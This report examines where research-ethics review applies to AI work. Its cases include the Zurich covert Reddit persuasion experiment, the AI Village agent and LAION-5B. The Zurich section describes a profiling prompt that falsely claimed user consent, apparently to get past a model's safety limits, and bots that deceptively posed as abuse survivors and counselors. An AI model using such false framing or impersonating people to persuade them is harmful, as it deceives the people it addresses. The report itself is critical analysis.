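# Where research-ethics review applies in AI and where the gaps are

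## What research-ethics review is and what sets it off

In research-ethics review, someone other than the researchers examines a research project for possible harm. In the best-known form, a committee reads the plan for a study on people and decides whether the study may start. American universities and hospitals call this committee an institutional review board, or IRB, while most other countries call it a research ethics committee. The term "ethics board" covers both.

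Ethics boards, funders, conferences and companies all review the ethics of AI research. Each looks at a project only when a particular event brings it to their attention, so a project that causes no such event gets no review, however risky it is. US law specifies in great detail what triggers review by an ethics board, so this section starts there.

### What an ethics board does

US federal rules require a board to have at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. Researchers send the board a protocol, a written plan of whom they will recruit, what they will ask of participants and what they will record. The board can approve the protocol, require changes or reject it, and it can suspend a study it has already approved. This is binding review, meaning the reviewers can stop the work.

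To approve a study, the board must find that the risks to participants are as low as sound design allows and are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge. It also checks that the researchers choose participants fairly, protect their privacy and obtain informed consent, which means explaining the study's purpose, procedures, risks and benefits before they agree to join. An exception that matters a good deal for AI allows a board to waive consent if the study poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver does not harm participants' rights and welfare, and the research would be impracticable without the waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). "Minimal risk" means roughly the risk of daily life or of a routine medical examination.

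American research-ethics boards got their legal basis in response to abusive research. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service watched syphilis progress in poor Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, and withheld treatment long after penicillin had become widely available. At Willowbrook, a New York institution for disabled children, researchers deliberately infected children with hepatitis. *Do you trust the Trump regime to rewrite the ethical standards* (butterchurn and Adaptive Arachnid, 2026), an activist newsletter post, describes the reforms that followed a 1972 leak to the press about Tuskegee. Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, and the commission it created published the Belmont Report in 1979. The report is based on respect for persons (people decide for themselves, and those less able to do so get extra protection), beneficence (researchers keep harm low and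 benefit high) and justice (no group carries an unfair share of the burden of research). These principles, and the regulation based on them, mostly concern what researchers owe to the people they study.

### The questions of the Common Rule

That regulation is the Common Rule (45 CFR 46, subpart A). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued it in 1991 with 15 other departments and agencies, and they revised it heavily in 2017. In practice it works as a series of questions, and it doesn't cover a project if the answer to any of the first three is "no".

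**Is it research?** The rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Whether the work is published does not decide the question. Iris Jenkins, who directs research integrity at Virginia Tech, spoke about the definition at a workshop held by the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) and recorded in *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024). She noted that an evaluation of one specific activity can involve people and still not count as research, because it yields no general knowledge. A company that tests a chatbot on customers only to fix that chatbot could make the same argument.

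**Does it involve a human subject?** A human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher does either of two things:

- obtains information or biological samples through intervention or interaction with the person, and then uses, studies or analyzes them; or
- obtains, uses, studies, analyzes or generates identifiable private information or identifiable samples.

Private information is what people can reasonably expect to stay private, such as a medical record. It is identifiable if the researcher knows the person's identity or if, in the rule's words, that identity "may readily be ascertained". Research on the same records with the names and addresses removed usually does not involve a human subject in the legal sense.

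Much depends here on the word "readily", and AI is making it harder to apply. Benjamin Silverman, who chairs ethics boards at the hospital group Mass General Brigham, argued at the OHRP workshop that AI can identify individuals in carefully anonymized records by matching patterns across seemingly unrelated datasets. On this view, identifiability is a matter of degree. But Silverman also saw problems with the obvious remedy of asking everyone in a huge medical dataset for consent. Doing so is hardly practicable, and those who agreed would be an unrepresentative group, so the resulting model might serve everyone else worse. Silverman said most medical AI models learn from existing records that researchers typically use under a waiver of consent. The 2017 revision requires regulators to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years.

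**Is the research federally supported, or covered by the institution's own commitment?** The Common Rule applies to research that a participating federal agency conducts or pays for. An institution that takes the money gives a written assurance that it will comply. Institutions could once extend that assurance to all their research, whoever funded it. According to a summary by Geisinger, a Pennsylvania health system, assurances since the 2017 revision cover only federally conducted or supported research, and the rest falls outside federal oversight. Many universities still send privately funded studies to their review boards under their own policies. The Common Rule doesn't require review of research that a company funds itself, though the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate rules for trials of drugs and medical devices.

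Exempt research involves people but does not need full review because it falls into one of eight listed categories, most of them low-risk. Several of these categories fit AI work well. One covers most surveys and interviews with adults. Another covers "benign behavioral interventions", which are brief, harmless tasks that adults agree to in advance. Teachers College, at Columbia University, gives as examples solving puzzles under various noise conditions and playing an economic game. A third covers the reuse of existing personal information if it is publicly available, or if the researchers record it in a form that does not readily identify people.

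*Revised Common Rule to Bring Welcome Changes to Exempt Status Research Categories*, from the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, warns researchers there that "exempt" is a slightly misleading word, because the board keeps some oversight of exempt studies. Some exemptions also require a limited review, in which a board member checks little more than the privacy safeguards or the terms of an earlier consent. Molly Klote, a former head of OHRP, told Retraction Watch (2025) that limited review did not seem to work, but said she had no data on this.

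Probably little AI research gets through all four questions and reaches a full board. Jenkins told the workshop that many AI projects will not readily fit the definition of human subjects research and that many of those that do may be exempt. Kevin McKee, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, added that boards review surprisingly few AI projects even among those with human participants. McKee's remark is more troubling because the review system was built for experiments with participants.

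### The harms a board sets aside

A board that reviews a project weighs only some of its possible harms. Under paragraph 46.111(a)(2) of the *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (Federal Register, 2017), boards compare the risks to subjects with the expected benefits and knowledge, but they should not count the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks they are responsible for. The rule gives effects on public policy as an example.

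This limit is defensible. A board that could refuse a study because of what others might do with the findings could block research whose findings it disliked, and a committee assembled to protect participants has no special skill at forecasting politics or technology. But the limit also excludes from review much of what worries people about AI. For example, if volunteers rate how persuasive a model's messages are, the board can consider whether the messages might upset or deceive them. It should not refuse the study because someone could later use the results to produce more effective propaganda.

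### One project, three steps

Suppose a team at a university hospital, funded by a federal grant, wants a model to help doctors summarize cases. The team fine-tunes an existing model, which means training it further on a narrower body of text. It uses public text first, then identifiable patient notes, and finally tests the model on volunteers.

Using the public text does not set off review. The work is research supported by a federal grant, but the team interacts with nobody, and textbooks and openly published articles contain no private information, so there is no human subject, even where the articles name real people. The model's capabilities do not affect whether review is required at this point.

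The patient notes trigger review because they are private and the team can tell whose they are. This makes the patients human subjects even though no one has spoken to them. Which law governs the review depends on where the team works. If the hospital's obligations under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, cover the team's use of the notes, that use is exempt from the Common Rule. The Congressional Research Service explains that this exemption exists to avoid duplicate regulation. The team still needs each patient's authorization or a waiver from an ethics board or a privacy board, so someone outside the team does check the project, but mainly how it handles the data. If the notes instead go to a computer science department that HIPAA does not cover, this exemption does not apply, and an ethics board must approve the protocol and either require consent or waive it.

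The identifiers could also be removed before training. If someone outside the team does this and hands over only the cleaned notes, there may be no human subject, but the answer is less clear if the team does it. At the OHRP workshop, Jenkins described a similar case in which researchers de-identify identifiable records and feed them to an AI tool. The researchers might argue that their study is not "about" any person, or that it is exempt. Jenkins suspected that boards do not treat such cases consistently, so two teams with the same plan could get different decisions from two universities.

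The volunteers are human subjects, even if the team doesn't record their names, because the team interacts with them and studies what they do. The test is probably exempt as a benign behavioral intervention if the volunteers are healthy adults who agree to spend half an hour summarizing invented cases with the model's help. If they are patients who will act on the model's summaries of their own illnesses, the test does not qualify, and the board has to approve it before any patient takes part.

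If a private company ran the whole project without federal money, the Common Rule would no longer apply to any of it. HIPAA would still limit how a hospital may release the notes, and FDA rules might apply if the model counts as a medical device, but the company could test its model on healthy volunteers without asking an ethics board.

### The planned revision

HHS intends to change these rules. The federal regulatory plan, which the White House budget office published on July 3, 2026 (LeadingAge, *2026 Regulatory Plan and Unified Agenda Released*, 2026), includes a revision of the Common Rule. In its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*, HHS says it is "considering" changes that would clarify terms, expand exemptions for certain low-risk research and make very small changes to a protocol easier to approve. The *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026) from APLU,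 an association of public universities, lists the revision at the "Proposed Rule Stage", which means that HHS is working on a proposal but has not necessarily published one.

None had appeared by late October 2026, when butterchurn and Adaptive Arachnid were still writing about "plans", and no news report up to early December mentions one. The current rule therefore remains in force.

Strong claims about the revision are premature because its text is missing. Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, a hostile newsletter post, focuses on HHS's wish to clarify "undue influence", the improper pressure or inducement that can make consent less than free. Gill reads this as an attack on informed consent. It may turn out to be one, but HHS has not yet offered a new definition to judge. Belizovsky (2026), writing in Hebrew for the Israeli science site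 Hayadan, is more careful and points out that nobody can yet tell which studies would leave the present system. Belizovsky also reports that HHS concedes that some studies would get less oversight and that institutions might apply the changes differently.

The 2017 revision moved in the same direction, widening the exempt categories and cutting back the yearly re-examination of ongoing studies, as a researcher told the medical writer Kusterbeck. Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer and the Future of US Clinical Trial Access Payment* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a June 2026 HHS campaign to get clinical trials started faster, with roundtables on ethics-board reform still to come. The Congressional Research Service, however, has asked whether the present protections are enough when researchers use identifiable private information to develop AI. None of the changes that HHS gives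 as examples addresses that question.

### The other reviewers, and four questions

Three other kinds of reviewer can examine AI work that an ethics board never sees. A funder can require a review of a project's wider risks before it releases a grant. An AI conference can let its reviewers flag a submitted paper for a separate ethics review. A release committee inside a company advises on or decides whether to launch a model.

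Bodies this different are hard to compare by their stated principles, which tend to sound alike. Four practical questions work better:

1. What triggers the review?
2. When does it happen: before the work begins, or only once there is a paper or a product?
3. Which harms do the reviewers consider?
4. Can they stop the work, or only give advice?

Under the Common Rule, an ethics board reviews federally supported research that involves human subjects, unless an exemption applies. The board considers harm to those subjects before anyone joins the study or researchers open any private records, and it can reject the study.

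## The University of Zurich's AI experiment on Reddit users

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on Reddit to see whether they could change people's minds. Reddit is a discussion site divided into forums called subreddits, which volunteer moderators run. The users who answered the comments were human subjects under the Common Rule's definition, and this was the kind of experiment that ethics boards exist to review. A university ethics committee reviewed the plan months before the first comment was posted, but the experiment still went wrong.

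The researchers chose r/ChangeMyView, or CMV, a subreddit with almost four million members. Users post opinions there and invite others to argue against them. A poster awards a "delta" to a reply that shifts their view. Deltas gave the researchers a ready-made measure of persuasion among people who were not paid and did not know they were in a study.

### The plan and the committee's advice

In April 2024 the ethics committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed a project on whether AI could make political debate less polarized. The Reddit experiment was the only one of the project's four studies to use AI bots, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The committee considered the experiment "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply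 fully with the platform's rules, according to university spokesperson Rita Ziegler in Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025).

Full compliance with the forum's rules would have ruled out the experiment the researchers ran, because CMV bans undisclosed AI content and the researchers later said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. Taken literally, the advice was close to a refusal. But the project also had an approval number, 24.04.01, which the researchers later quoted to the forum's moderators. They ran the experiment without telling anyone on the forum.

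The committee had no power to stop the project. Ziegler said its assessments are recommendations without legal force and that the researchers are responsible for their own work. Switzerland's Human Research Act sends some studies to a cantonal ethics committee instead, but it covers only research on diseases and on the structure and function of the human body. Studies that only collect data on behavior usually fall outside it, according to the faculty committee's guide for applicants, *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (University of Zurich, 2025).

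The committee's rules of procedure, *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), allow it to issue a positive, conditionally positive, or negative opinion. An opinion is valid for up to four years. The rules contain no procedure for checking on a study after it starts.

They also do not cover what happens if the researcher leaves. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher left in September 2024, before starting the experiment, and that no Zurich researchers or students were working on it while it ran. If so, the experiment relied on an opinion from a university that did not regard the experiment as its own.

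### Whether the committee saw the change of method

In *META*, the post that made the experiment public, the forum's moderators wrote that the committee had authorized "values based arguments" (CMV Mod Team, 2025). After the review, the researchers switched to arguments tailored to each user without first consulting the committee.

The moderators say that the researchers never sought approval for the change to a personalized version. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) says the same but cites no separate evidence. The university's statements to Retraction Watch and Swissinfo neither confirm nor deny it. The moderators were in a good position to know, because they had corresponded with both the researchers and the university, and nobody involved seems to have contradicted them. The committee therefore probably never saw the personalized version.

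It is less clear that the researchers broke a rule by not going back to the committee. The moderators reported that the researchers had cited a provision for group applications, which allows a team to apply before it has settled the details of every study. The rules of procedure do contain such a provision. Under these rules, a team "should" file an amendment if a change is potentially problematic according to the committee's checklist, particularly if the team can no longer clearly answer "no" to a question it had previously answered "no."

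The checklist in use at the time was probably the Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2022). Its questions include whether people will take part without knowing it and whether the researchers will deceive them. A plan to post undisclosed AI comments requires a "yes" to the first question and arguably to both. Another question covers sensitive information, but only information that researchers ask participants to reveal, and the Zurich team had an AI model infer it from old posts instead. A researcher could therefore have completed the checklist in good faith and concluded that profiling hundreds of strangers changed none of the answers. The question about psychological harm might have caught the profiling, but the researchers themselves would have answered it.

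### How the experiment worked

The researchers described their method in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*. For each new post on the forum, their system went through these steps:

1. An AI model discarded posts that nobody could answer without knowledge of events after 2023, because the models used to write replies might not have it.
2. The system assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions, balancing them by topic and by how easy the post was to read.
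3. In the personalized condition only, a model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
4. Language models wrote 16 candidate replies.
5. Another model compared the replies in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until one was left.
6. An account posing as an ordinary user posted the winner after a random delay of between 10 minutes and three hours, usually about 15 minutes.

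A researcher read every comment before it went up, to make sure that it was not harmful or unethical.

404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the prompt used for profiling, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, so the model need not worry about ethics or privacy. Alpert and Adams read this as a way around the model's safety restrictions. This is the most likely explanation, since the statement has no other obvious use.

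The draft gives these results:

| Condition | What the models had to work with | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post's title and text | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalized | The post and the poster's inferred traits | 18% | 13–25% |
| Community-aligned | The post, with a model fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | – | 3% | 2–3% |

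The researchers concluded that their AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. There are several reasons to doubt that ratio. The system commented on 1,061 posts, but the analysis covers only 478 because the researchers dropped every post that was later deleted. If posters who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining sample overstates the AI's persuasiveness. The human baseline includes every direct reply to a post, even careless ones, whereas the AI posted only the best of 16 attempts. A delta shows only that a user reported a change of mind at the time, and nobody checked whether it lasted. Alpert and Adams add that some of the users the bots persuaded may have been bots themselves.

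The comparison between the AI conditions is sounder, because the system assigned posts to them at random. Personalization raised the success rate by only about one percentage point, far less than the margin of error. It relied on profiling users, which was the most intrusive part of the experiment and apparently the part that the committee had not seen.

The draft also reports that no forum user voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments. But Reddit itself removed 21 of the 34 accounts, as Alpert and Adams point out, so the company was better at detecting the bots than the forum's members were.

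### Why the comment counts differ

Press reports often give a total of 1,783 AI comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analyzed the archive that the moderators later released and found 1,532 comments on 1,515 threads. The Zurich researchers' figure of 1,061 is a count of posts, not comments.

No source fully reconciles these numbers. Follow-up replies cannot account for the gap between 1,061 posts and 1,532 comments, because the archive has only 17 more comments than threads. The draft's count may be incomplete, since the draft describes the experiment as "still ongoing". The archive also covers five subreddits, while the draft discusses only CMV. In a press report archived by the AI Incident Database, a university spokesperson had described the project as using chatbots "in online forums and subreddits", so the plan may have extended beyond CMV from the start.

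The archive holds 1,532 comments, 251 fewer than the press total. It covers 33 accounts, one fewer than the researchers disclosed, but the missing account could explain the whole gap only if it had posted more than five times as many comments as the average account. Deleted comments are a likelier cause. The archive's count is safer to use when describing what the comments contained, because other people can check it.

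### Who the bots claimed to be

The moderators' post quotes a comment in which a bot posed as a male survivor of statutory rape and described what had happened when he was 15. Other accounts posed as a trauma counselor specializing in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. All of these comments had passed the researchers' check for harmful content.

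Jaidka and Ahmed measured how common this was by having a language model, Llama 3.3, label each of the 1,532 comments. They found that 67.2% used identity in some way. The bot referred to an identity of the other person or of a group under discussion in 46.1% of comments, and claimed an identity of its own in 42.9%. About a fifth of the comments did both.

The 67.2% is not a rate of impersonation, because the label for referring to identity could apply to a comment that merely mentioned teenagers or American tourists. The 42.9% is closer to one, though it covers claims as different as being a rape survivor and working in tech. Jaidka and Ahmed checked 100 of the identity labels by hand and found no systematic errors. They could not tell which condition a comment came from, so the data do not show whether personalization made false identities more common. Even so, a machine claimed a personal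 identity in 657 comments, which is hard to explain as a few that the researcher on duty missed.

### Disclosure and what followed

The researchers wrote to the moderators on March 17, 2025, after they had finished collecting data. They apologized for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication, review how the study had gained approval, apologize publicly and require researchers to get moderators' permission in future.

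The chair of the ethics committee replied that a careful investigation had taken place and that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. The committee could not forbid publication. The university also thought that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, because the project "yields important insights" and the risks, including trauma, were "minimal". The moderators published a full account on April 26.

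Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", banned the remaining accounts and announced formal legal demands. By April 29 the researchers had decided not to publish, which the university said was their own choice. They later offered a "full and deeply felt apology". Public access to the draft ended, but Retraction Watch had kept a copy, so the findings still circulate without peer review or named authors.

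The university announced a further internal investigation, which was to cover the university's own review process. The canton's data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, told Swissinfo that she was concerned about the profiling of users but had not opened a formal inquiry. She first had to establish whether the university or private individuals had run the experiment. Neither the university nor the commissioner appears to have published any findings since. The formal warning is the only sanction on record in Switzerland, and it may have gone to the lead researcher who had left the university's employment in September 2024.

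### When researchers may do without consent

The researchers defended the experiment as controlled and low-risk. They said it tested abilities that anyone could already use and that malicious actors could exploit at scale, according to *Zurich Uni's secret AI experiment manipulated Redditors' opinions*. They argued in their draft that earlier studies had mostly tested paid volunteers who knew they were being observed, and so revealed little about how people react in ordinary life.

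Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" and denied that deceiving people without their consent was low-risk, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. Dominique Sprumont, who heads the research ethics commission of the canton of Vaud, objected less to the deception than to the fact that the researchers willfully broke rules on which a community had built its trust. Sprumont also held that "bad science is bad ethics" and thought the experiment was poor science.

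Deception by itself does not make a study unethical. Psychologists often hide the purpose of an experiment, because people who know it behave differently. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, set out the usual conditions for going without consent in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*:

- The risk is no greater than the risks of daily life.
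- No other scientific method could answer the question.
- The knowledge is valuable enough to justify the waiver.
- The researchers debrief participants as soon as possible. They tell them that the study took place and why nobody asked them, and let them withdraw their data.

Hurst added that research inside a community needs permission from whoever is responsible for that community. Researchers ask a school's administration before starting an experiment there, and Hurst thought they should have asked Reddit's moderators for permission in the same way.

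The experiment does badly on this list. Hurst thought the bot posing as a trauma therapist probably made the experiment more than low-risk, since most people do not share traumatic events in daily life. Whether the researchers could have used another method depends on what they wanted to learn. Researchers can use volunteers to test whether AI can write persuasive arguments. OpenAI did something similar, using a downloaded copy of CMV's posts and having testers judge the AI's replies, so no forum user unknowingly dealt with a bot. But it is hard to see how anyone could get full consent and still study how undisclosed bots fare on a real forum. This is the researchers' best argument. It would have been stronger if they had needed the false identities and the profiling for such a study, but their own results suggest that they did not need the profiling.

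The researchers promised in their draft to disclose the experiment to the community afterwards, but most users learned of it from the moderators, almost six weeks after the researchers had told the moderators. Zurich's guide for applicants requires researchers to explain a deception immediately after data collection and, if they gathered data covertly, to get participants' written consent before using the data. The committee's advice sheet, the University of Zurich's *Tipps zur Erstellung eines Ethik-Antrags* (2025), extends the duty to debrief to online experiments and, where possible, to people who drop out early. It also quotes a Swiss Psychological Society guideline that permits deception only if the expected benefit outweighs the deception and no method without deception would work. The current versions of both documents postdate the experiment, but in 2021 the committee's rules already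 required research to follow the society's guidelines.

If the study had been federally funded in the United States, it would probably have needed a full review. The exemption for benign behavioral interventions covers deception only if participants agree beforehand that researchers may mislead them. A board could still have waived consent if it judged that the conditions for a waiver were met, but it would also have had to consider telling the users afterwards, which the Common Rule requires "whenever appropriate".

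Hurst said that, as a member of the committee, she would have asked for the moderators' permission and a debriefing, but might not have foreseen that the AI would pose as a therapist or a victim of abuse. A committee that reviews a plan in April cannot know what a language model will write in November, but it can ask which identities the model will be allowed to claim.

### Consent, company data and autonomous agents

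Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues studied AI persuasion on a far larger scale, with their participants' consent. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with AI models. The study had three ethics approvals, one from a board at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The researchers found that personalization affected persuasion less than how developers had trained and prompted the models. Because the participants knew they were in a study, the experiment cannot show what happens on a real forum, but it answered much of what the Zurich team wanted to know without deceiving a community.

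Companies can experiment on their users with far less scrutiny. In January 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week, showing some of them fewer cheerful posts and others fewer gloomy ones, and measured the emotional words in what they wrote. The effect was tiny, but the paper caused a scandal when it came out in 2014. Two of its three authors had ties to Cornell University, yet Cornell's ethics board did not review the experiment. The university reasoned that its researchers had not done research on human subjects, because Facebook had run the experiment and they had seen only the results, not individual users' data. Facebook, as a privately funded company, had no duty to seek an ethics board's review. For consent it relied on its data use policy, which users accept when they sign up.

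Alpert and Adams judge the Zurich experiment to be worse, because the manipulation was more personal and more political and broke the platform's rules. That seems right about the experiments, but the comparison of their review is less reassuring. The Zurich committee at least saw a plan and objected to parts of it. If Reddit had run the same test on its own users, it would not have broken anyone else's rules, and no ethics board would have had to review it. Companies routinely show different versions of a product to different users to see which works better, and a test of a chatbot's persuasiveness can look similar from the outside.

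The AI Village raises a problem that neither case does. The nonprofit Sage runs this project, in which AI agents with their own computers and email accounts pursue open-ended goals together while anyone can watch. In December 2025 Sage asked the agents to perform random acts of kindness. On Christmas Day one of them, running Claude Opus 4.5, sent an unsolicited thank-you email to Rob Pike, a well-known programmer, who responded furiously in public. Sage then changed the agents' instructions to stop such messages.

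In the Zurich experiment, a person read each comment before it was posted, while in the AI Village the agent chose the recipient, wrote the email and sent it. An unwanted email does much less harm than an AI posing as a rape survivor, but the agent chose whom to contact, so no protocol could have listed Pike as a participant. An ethics board might not have counted him as one even if it had known about him, because the Common Rule protects people a researcher gathers information about, and Sage was studying its agents. On that reading, people an autonomous agent contacts during an experiment are bystanders, and a board has no clear duty to consider them.

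### What Zurich has and has not changed

After the scandal, the ethics committee announced that it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments begin. Its current documents only partly reflect these commitments.

The ethics committee's opinions are still advisory, and the wording on when to seek one is now softer. The 2022 checklist told researchers to apply to the committee if they answered "yes" to any of the main questions. The University of Zurich's current version, *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026), says only that an application is "recommended". The September 2025 guide still accepts group applications whose details are not settled. If plans change, it requires a new application only when a "no" on the checklist becomes a "yes", and it still leaves researchers to check this themselves.

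Ethics review would improve most by considering harm to communities. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, had asked whether CMV could still serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people. Losing that trust would harm everyone who uses the forum, including those who never encountered a bot. The university's finding of minimal risk, which mentioned trauma, seems to have been about individuals. An American review board would have had the same difficulty, since the Common Rule requires it to weigh risks to subjects.

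The current checklist includes a question, absent from the 2022 version, on whether a study might conflict with the norms of the place or platform where its participants are. Its notes mention online platforms by name. According to the notes, research can harm a group or society even when it respects each participant's rights, and researchers will often need to work with the group's representatives. The committee could have added the question at any time after 2022, so it may predate the scandal. Researchers must weigh and justify any departure from a platform's rules, but they do not have to obey them. The Zurich team had a justification, and the moderators, who say they would have refused permission, would still have no vote in the review.

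## LAION-5B and the review of training datasets

The Reddit experiment went to the Zurich committee because the researchers planned to interact with people. Much AI research instead trains models on people's words and pictures, collected from the web without contacting anyone. LAION-5B, which its makers presented in 2022 as the largest public set of captioned images, shows how the present rules treat such work. A university's ethics office and a major AI conference both considered the dataset, but it still contained links to images of child sexual abuse, which an outside researcher reported a year after the conference.

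### How LAION built the dataset

LAION is a German non-profit whose unpaid contributors organized the LAION-5B project on an open chat server. Its sponsors were Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. With *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) wanted to give ordinary researchers the kind of large captioned-image dataset that only a few companies had. OpenAI, for example, had trained CLIP, a model that judges how well a picture and a text match, on 400 million captioned images that it never released.

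The team built its own collection in four steps:

1. A program went through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and picked out images with alt-text, the description a page stores for readers who cannot see the picture.
2. About 300 small cloud computers downloaded the images. Software discarded tiny files and texts of fewer than five characters.
3. CLIP turned each image and each text into a list of numbers, *u* and *v*. The program computed the cosine of the angle between the two, *u·v* / (|*u*||*v*|), which is higher the better the picture and the text match. It dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all others below 0.26.
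4. Further programs scored the remaining pairs for watermarks and for sexual or otherwise offensive content.

The matching test in step 3 removed about 90% of roughly 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion. LAION published the web addresses, texts and scores but not the images, which users had to download themselves.

The team used CLIP again to filter out illegal images, and warned that automated filters were "far from perfect". It kept and tagged material that was merely offensive so that other researchers could study it. It strongly recommended using the dataset only for academic research, but LAION released the data under a license that allows commercial use, and the makers of Stable Diffusion had already trained their model on parts of the dataset.

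### The review it had

While LAION was still filtering the data for LAION-5B, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) examined LAION-400M, a smaller forerunner. Their paper, *Multimodal datasets*, warned of misogyny, pornography and malignant stereotypes in such collections. The LAION-5B team cited this audit in its datasheet, a standard questionnaire that dataset makers fill in about their own work, as a reason to keep the dataset out of products.

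The datasheet for *LAION-5B* also includes a question about ethics review. The team answered that it had written to the office responsible for human-subjects research at the University of Washington, where two of the authors worked. The office replied that the project did not need ethics-board review because the team did not intervene with the people in the pictures and the data were public. The board therefore neither reviewed nor approved the dataset.

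The other review came from NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, which accepted the paper for its datasets track. According to the team's datasheet, the conference's ethics review found "no serious ethical issues". NeurIPS (2022) confirmed ethical issues in 31 submissions that year. It rated two of them minor, 25 serious and four severe enough for the ethics chairs to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. If the datasheet is right, LAION-5B was not among the serious or severe cases. For datasets that did raise concerns, the ethics reviewers often recommended fuller documentation of consent, privacy and outside oversight. The paper later won an Outstanding Paper Award (Helmholtz, *JSC Researchers Receive Outstanding Paper Award at NeurIPS 2022*, 2023).

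NeurIPS could not have prevented the release of LAION-5B, because LAION had scheduled it for the end of March 2022 and the conference reviews papers over the summer. Rejecting the paper would have kept it out of the program but left the dataset online.

### What Stanford found

Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (December 2023) reported child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B. Thiel's research group, the Stanford Internet Observatory, announced the finding in *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, which mentions hundreds of known images. LAION later put the count at 1,008 working links to confirmed or likely abuse material, or about one in every 5.8 million entries.

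The rate is low, but Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who downloaded the whole dataset "absolutely" had abuse images unless they had taken extraordinary measures. 404 Media's article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, also says LAION's leaders had shown in public chats that they knew this could happen.

LAION took its datasets offline on December 19, the day the Stanford report was published (LAION, 2023). After speaking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it pointed out that European data protection law required the abuse material to be deleted immediately. It has since complained that it learned of the findings from the press one day before the report came out, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is reasonable, because an early warning would have let LAION remove the links before news coverage led people to look for them.

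### How LAION reissued it

On August 30, 2024, LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of the dataset. To clean it, LAION used hashes, short codes computed from files that can be used to identify them. Child-protection organizations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images, and LAION could compare these with the hashes of its own images without opening any pictures. It had computed its hashes in early 2023, after a study of how attackers could slip false samples into such datasets, to guard against that kind of attack.

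| Source of the list | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation (UK) | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel, Stanford | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All lists, without duplicates | – | 2,236 |

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, since many of the links were probably dead by then. The true number could well be higher, because that figure covers only images that these organizations already knew about. The three counts add up to 2,861, so at most 625 of the links can have been on more than one list, and each of the two longer lists missed hundreds of images that another list contained. Hashes of this type also fail to match if someone has resized or re-saved a picture.

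The matches were a small part of the clean-up. LAION also removed about 65 million entries that had both a very high score for sexual content and suspicious keywords, and 176 million from a stricter version. Human Rights Watch had reported 399 links to pictures that might reveal private details about children. LAION could confirm only some of them but removed every match. The new versions hold about 5.5 billion pairs, and users must state their affiliation to get them.

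None of this affects the copies that people had already made or the models they had trained. In Partnership on AI's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, the child-safety group Thorn names Stable Diffusion 1.5 as a model whose training data can contain such material even though its developers were well-intentioned.

LAION concluded that filters alone cannot keep abuse images out, and that anyone who collects data from the web should get hash lists from expert organizations. It could have acted on that sooner, since by December 2023 it had its own hashes and was already working with the Internet Watch Foundation. However, the foundation's list would have identified only a handful of the links.

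### What the NeurIPS datasets track asks now

The NeurIPS track is now called Evaluations and Datasets, and its rules are more detailed than the ones LAION met. Under the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS (2026), authors who submit a new dataset must provide:

- a Croissant file, which is a description of the dataset in a standard form that software can read;
- "responsible AI" entries in that file on the data's limits, known biases, personal or sensitive information, intended uses and social impact;
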